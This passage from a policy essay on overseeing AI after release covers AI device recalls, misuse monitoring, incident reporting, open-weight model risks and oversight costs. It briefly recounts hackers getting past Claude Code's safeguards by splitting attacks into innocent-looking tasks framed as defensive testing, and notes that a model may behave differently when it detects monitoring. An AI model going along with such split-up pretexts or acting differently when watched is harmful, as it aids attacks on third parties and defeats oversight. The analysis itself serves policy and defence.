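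A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes this link less certain. It examined 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, but the gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Whether the AI came with its own hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices with their own hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices.

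Clinical testing before release probably prevents some recalls, but 13 devices that had a clinical study were still recalled. Ren and colleagues also found that recalls were especially common among devices with reports of usage problems, in which people didn't use the device as its maker expected. Testing the software alone would not find such problems.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies data to confirm that the device works. A good early result would let the company sell the device for a limited time, and the company would need evidence from use to keep selling it.

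### Misuse that developers noticed

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) noted that some AI companies scan conversations to find state-backed hackers and close their accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they were doing defensive testing. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. Three months earlier, the company had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them.

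These attacks would have been hard to find in a test that judges one request at a time. The cases are good evidence that monitoring can catch serious misuse, but they don't show what share of misuse it catches, because companies can only report the campaigns they notice.

### Why monitoring is hard

CAISI's report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest survey of what gets in the way. The team held three workshops in the spring of 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one that brought together AI developers, companies that use AI, evaluators and academics. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted what people had said and written by the kind of monitoring and the kind of difficulty. Each of the six kinds of monitoring has its own problems:

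| Kind of monitoring | A difficulty in the CAISI report | What it could mean for a prescription chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The right answer often arrives late or never | Nobody knows a renewal was wrong until the patient falls ill |
| Operations | Logs are scattered across many computers | The pharmacy, the chatbot company and the model's developer each hold part of the record |
| Human factors | Users ignore requests for feedback | Only unhappy patients answer the survey |
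| Security | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring | The record looks cleaner than the chatbot's usual behavior |
| Compliance | Rules are complex and keep changing | A renewal that is legal in one state may be illegal in the next |
| Large-scale impacts | A harm can be too spread out to see in any one person | Thousands of patients stay on a drug slightly too long |

Other difficulties affect every kind of monitoring. A model's developer may not know what its customers use the model for unless they tell it, and privacy promises to those customers can prevent it from sharing what it does know. Employees use AI through personal accounts that their employers can't see. There are few agreed standards for what to measure, and some participants didn't know what to do when they found something odd. Companies also have little reason to pay for monitoring if their customers won't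 pay for it.

The report collects opinions, so it can't show how often monitoring fails or which difficulty does the most damage. The participants talked a lot about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the papers was about security. This suggests that people who run these systems may be struggling with problems that researchers have neglected.

### Reports of harm

Much oversight depends on people reporting what went wrong. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but a patient, a pharmacist or a doctor is often the first to notice one.

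Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, explain what a government has to settle before a reporting system can work. For prescription chatbots, it would have to decide:

- which events to report, such as any renewal that puts a patient in the hospital
- what a report must contain, such as the drugs involved and the software version
- who must report, and who else may
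- how quickly they must do it
- who receives the reports and how they use them
- what penalties and legal protections apply

Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for severe, narrowly defined events and make the rest voluntary. A broader duty might give the agency too many poor reports to handle or discourage people from reporting. Voluntary reports could also cover near misses, such as a dangerous prescription renewal that a pharmacist stopped. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

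Most harms go unreported in a voluntary system because someone has to notice the harm, suspect the software and file a report. If a chatbot makes 1,000 harmful errors in a year, and people notice the harm in 40% of cases, suspect the software in a quarter of those, and report a fifth of the cases in which they suspect it, the agency receives 20 reports. KFF Health News notes that critics call the FDA's mostly voluntary reporting system for drugs and devices underused and full of late or incomplete information.

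#### From reports to rates

It is also hard to turn reports into an error rate. Let *N* be the number of times people use the chatbot, *p* the share of uses that cause harm, and *q* the share of harms that someone reports. The expected number of reports is

*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*

and so *p* = *R*/(*Nq*). With 20 reports, a million uses and 2% of harms reported, the rate is 0.1%. But an agency rarely knows *N* or *q*. If there were between 500,000 and 2 million uses, and people reported between 1% and 10% of harms, the same 20 reports would fit any rate from 0.01% to 0.4%. The highest of these is 40 times the lowest.

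Comparisons between companies can go wrong for the same reason. A company that puts a large "report a problem" button in its app will receive more complaints than a rival that hides the form, even if its product is safer. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors pushed for early launches. These companies may also have sold more units, so more people could find faults.

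Self-driving cars have better data than most AI systems, but the data are still hard to interpret. American regulators collect crash reports from the companies that make and run the cars, but Lin and colleagues point out that some companies learn of more crashes than others, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that early reports may be unverified. California has also published how often the technology disengaged during road tests, but the companies tested on different routes, and the state says the figures are not meant for comparing companies.

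Regulators can fix part of this by requiring companies to report how often people use a product. Stein and Dunlop note that credit card companies already send anonymized payment data continuously to Britain's statistics office. Random checks are better because they don't depend on anyone complaining. If pharmacists review 2,000 randomly chosen renewals and find two harmful errors, the estimated rate is 0.1%. That estimate is rough because there are so few errors, but the agency can improve it by checking more renewals.

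Reports are useful even when no one can calculate a rate from them. In the warfarin case, three complaints about one drug combination would have been enough for the company to look for a fault. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and reports of serious events will be enough on their own for medical AI, and want developers to actively look for problems as well.

Somebody also has to act on the reports. Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective steps. They add that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

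### Models that nobody can recall

Oversight after release is hardest for open-weight models, because people can run downloaded copies on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor how they are used or take them back.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to deal with part of this danger in advance. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps in late October 2026 and published the model's parameters, or weights, in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability growing during the later stages of training, partly because general training data contained material on computer security. Moonshot removed such material from those stages and kept ordinary programming tasks.

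It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, succeeded on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%. Removing the data therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase over Kimi K3.

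Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers do. But the released model is still very good at breaking into software.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit because each time another company releases a closed model that is better at hacking, the rule lets Moonshot release a more capable open model too.

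The rule also treats models with the same abilities as equally dangerous. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. But Anthropic can monitor how people use Mythos 5, close accounts and add new safeguards, while anyone who has downloaded Kimi can remove its safeguards. A law that gave both developers the same relief for the same score would ignore this difference.

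AISI published its results on December 8, about five weeks after Moonshot released Kimi's weights. If outside testers find a new danger in a hosted model after release, the company can still respond. Because Kimi's weights were already public, AISI could use its results to warn defenders but not to change the release. The Decoder reports that AISI has called the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

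#### More testing or a limited release

Release tests matter more for an open-weight model because the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests miss a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm a month. If the company hosts the model and finds and fixes the flaw after two months, the expected harm is $1 million (5% × $20 million). If it publishes the weights and people use the copies for three years, the expected harm is $18 million (5% × $360 million). An extra test that costs $2 million and halves the chance of missing the flaw would reduce the expected harm by $9 million for the open model but only $500,000 for the hosted one.

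The tests should also cover what the model could do after people modify it. Testers could remove its safeguards, retrain it on hacking material and measure the time and money this takes. If someone could restore its hacking ability in a weekend for $5,000, removing hacking material from the training data would give little protection. Removing data can give more lasting protection, however. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without material on biological threats resisted extensive retraining on it. But the researchers filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model and removed material only from later stages.

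Better testing can't solve the whole problem, because tests are a poor guide to what attackers will think of later. A developer may have to limit the release of a model with the most dangerous abilities. It could give the weights only to vetted organizations, or offer the model as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights, to see how people try to misuse it. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before it published the weights, which is too little time to learn much about misuse.

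Limiting open models has drawbacks. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Researchers can study open models more freely, and Moonshot argues that these models help organizations find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review. Holding back one model may also achieve little if others are available. On Moonshot's test, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, higher than the released version of Kimi.

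A delay can still be worthwhile. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws that closed models find, and they would have more time if developers of open models waited longer to release them.

### What oversight costs

Rao and colleagues list money, computing power and staff among the main barriers to monitoring but don't quantify them. Only scattered figures exist. OpenAI estimates that its extended monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring would add 20 cents to a task that costs a dollar to run. A company that sells expensive work can afford that, but it is harder for one that offers a free chatbot.

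The staff who review flagged conversations can cost more than the computers that flag them. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. An automatic monitor catches 90 of these but also flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, or about 100,000 a day. If an employee spends two minutes on each flagged conversation, the company needs more than 400 people working eight-hour days. At $40 an hour, they would cost about $49 million a year. A second automatic check could remove most false alarms, but it would also miss some of the misuse.

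The oversight in this example would also reduce users' privacy. More than 99.9% of the conversations that employees read would be innocent, and some would be about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Removing names only partly protects users, because the time and details of a conversation can identify them. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A company can reduce the intrusion by reporting only totals and letting staff read a conversation only when there is strong evidence of serious harm, but then it will notice fewer unusual problems.

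Oversight after release also requires government staff. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for 40. An office this small may leave most reports unread if a law sends it thousands of them about AI incidents.

Oversight can also cause delay. One participant in CAISI's workshops said that an organization could take months to approve even a field study exempt from the usual rules on research with people. By then, the company might have replaced the system the researchers wanted to study.

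People most easily overlook the harm done when a regulator or a company acts on a false or exaggerated alarm and users lose a product that helps them. Zelnorm, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, was one of the three withdrawals in Downing and colleagues' study. It left the American market in 2007 because of a possible risk to the heart. In 2019, the FDA let it return for women under 65 without a history of heart disease. If the later decision was right, many patients who could have taken it safely went without it for 12 years. A narrower restriction in 2007 might have protected the people at risk while letting others keep taking the drug.

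### When the costs justify relief

These costs are a good reason to relax some duties but not others. A company pays for monitoring every day, even if nothing goes wrong. It pays very little for a regulator's power to order a recall until a recall happens. Liability is in between, because the company has to buy insurance, but a safe product should be cheaper to insure. The cost of monitoring is therefore a reason to require less of it, but has little bearing on whether an injured patient should be able to sue.

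Whether a monitoring program is worth its cost depends heavily on how many patients use the chatbot. If a program costs $300,000 a year and prevents $25 of harm per patient, it is worth the money for a chatbot with more than 12,000 patients. A company with 2,000 patients would spend $150 on each of them to prevent $25 of harm. It would make sense to excuse that company from running its own program if it kept a complaints line, reported serious injuries and joined a registry that several small companies paid for together.

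It is also reasonable to lift an oversight duty when it produces information that somebody already has, or when a long series of random checks has found very few errors. A therapy app might be exempted from storing conversations in a central database if its developer can measure its failures another way, for example with patients who agree to let researchers read theirs. Users of a spelling checker will notice most of its mistakes themselves, and the mistakes do little damage, so an address for complaints may be enough.

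The case for relief from oversight is much weaker when users can't recognize a harm, such as an unnecessary biopsy after software misreads a mammogram. Patients won't complain about a mistake they never learn of, so the company's record will look clean. Monitoring such a product is expensive because someone has to compare its answers with later diagnoses, but without that comparison nobody will know how often it fails.

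A developer of open-weight models has an unusual claim to exemption from oversight in use, because it can't monitor copies on other people's computers and no law should require it to. It can still warn users about flaws, release a corrected version and give people a way to report problems. A legislature that excuses it from monitoring should require more testing before release, because an open-weight developer that neither tests thoroughly nor monitors leaves all the risk to other people.
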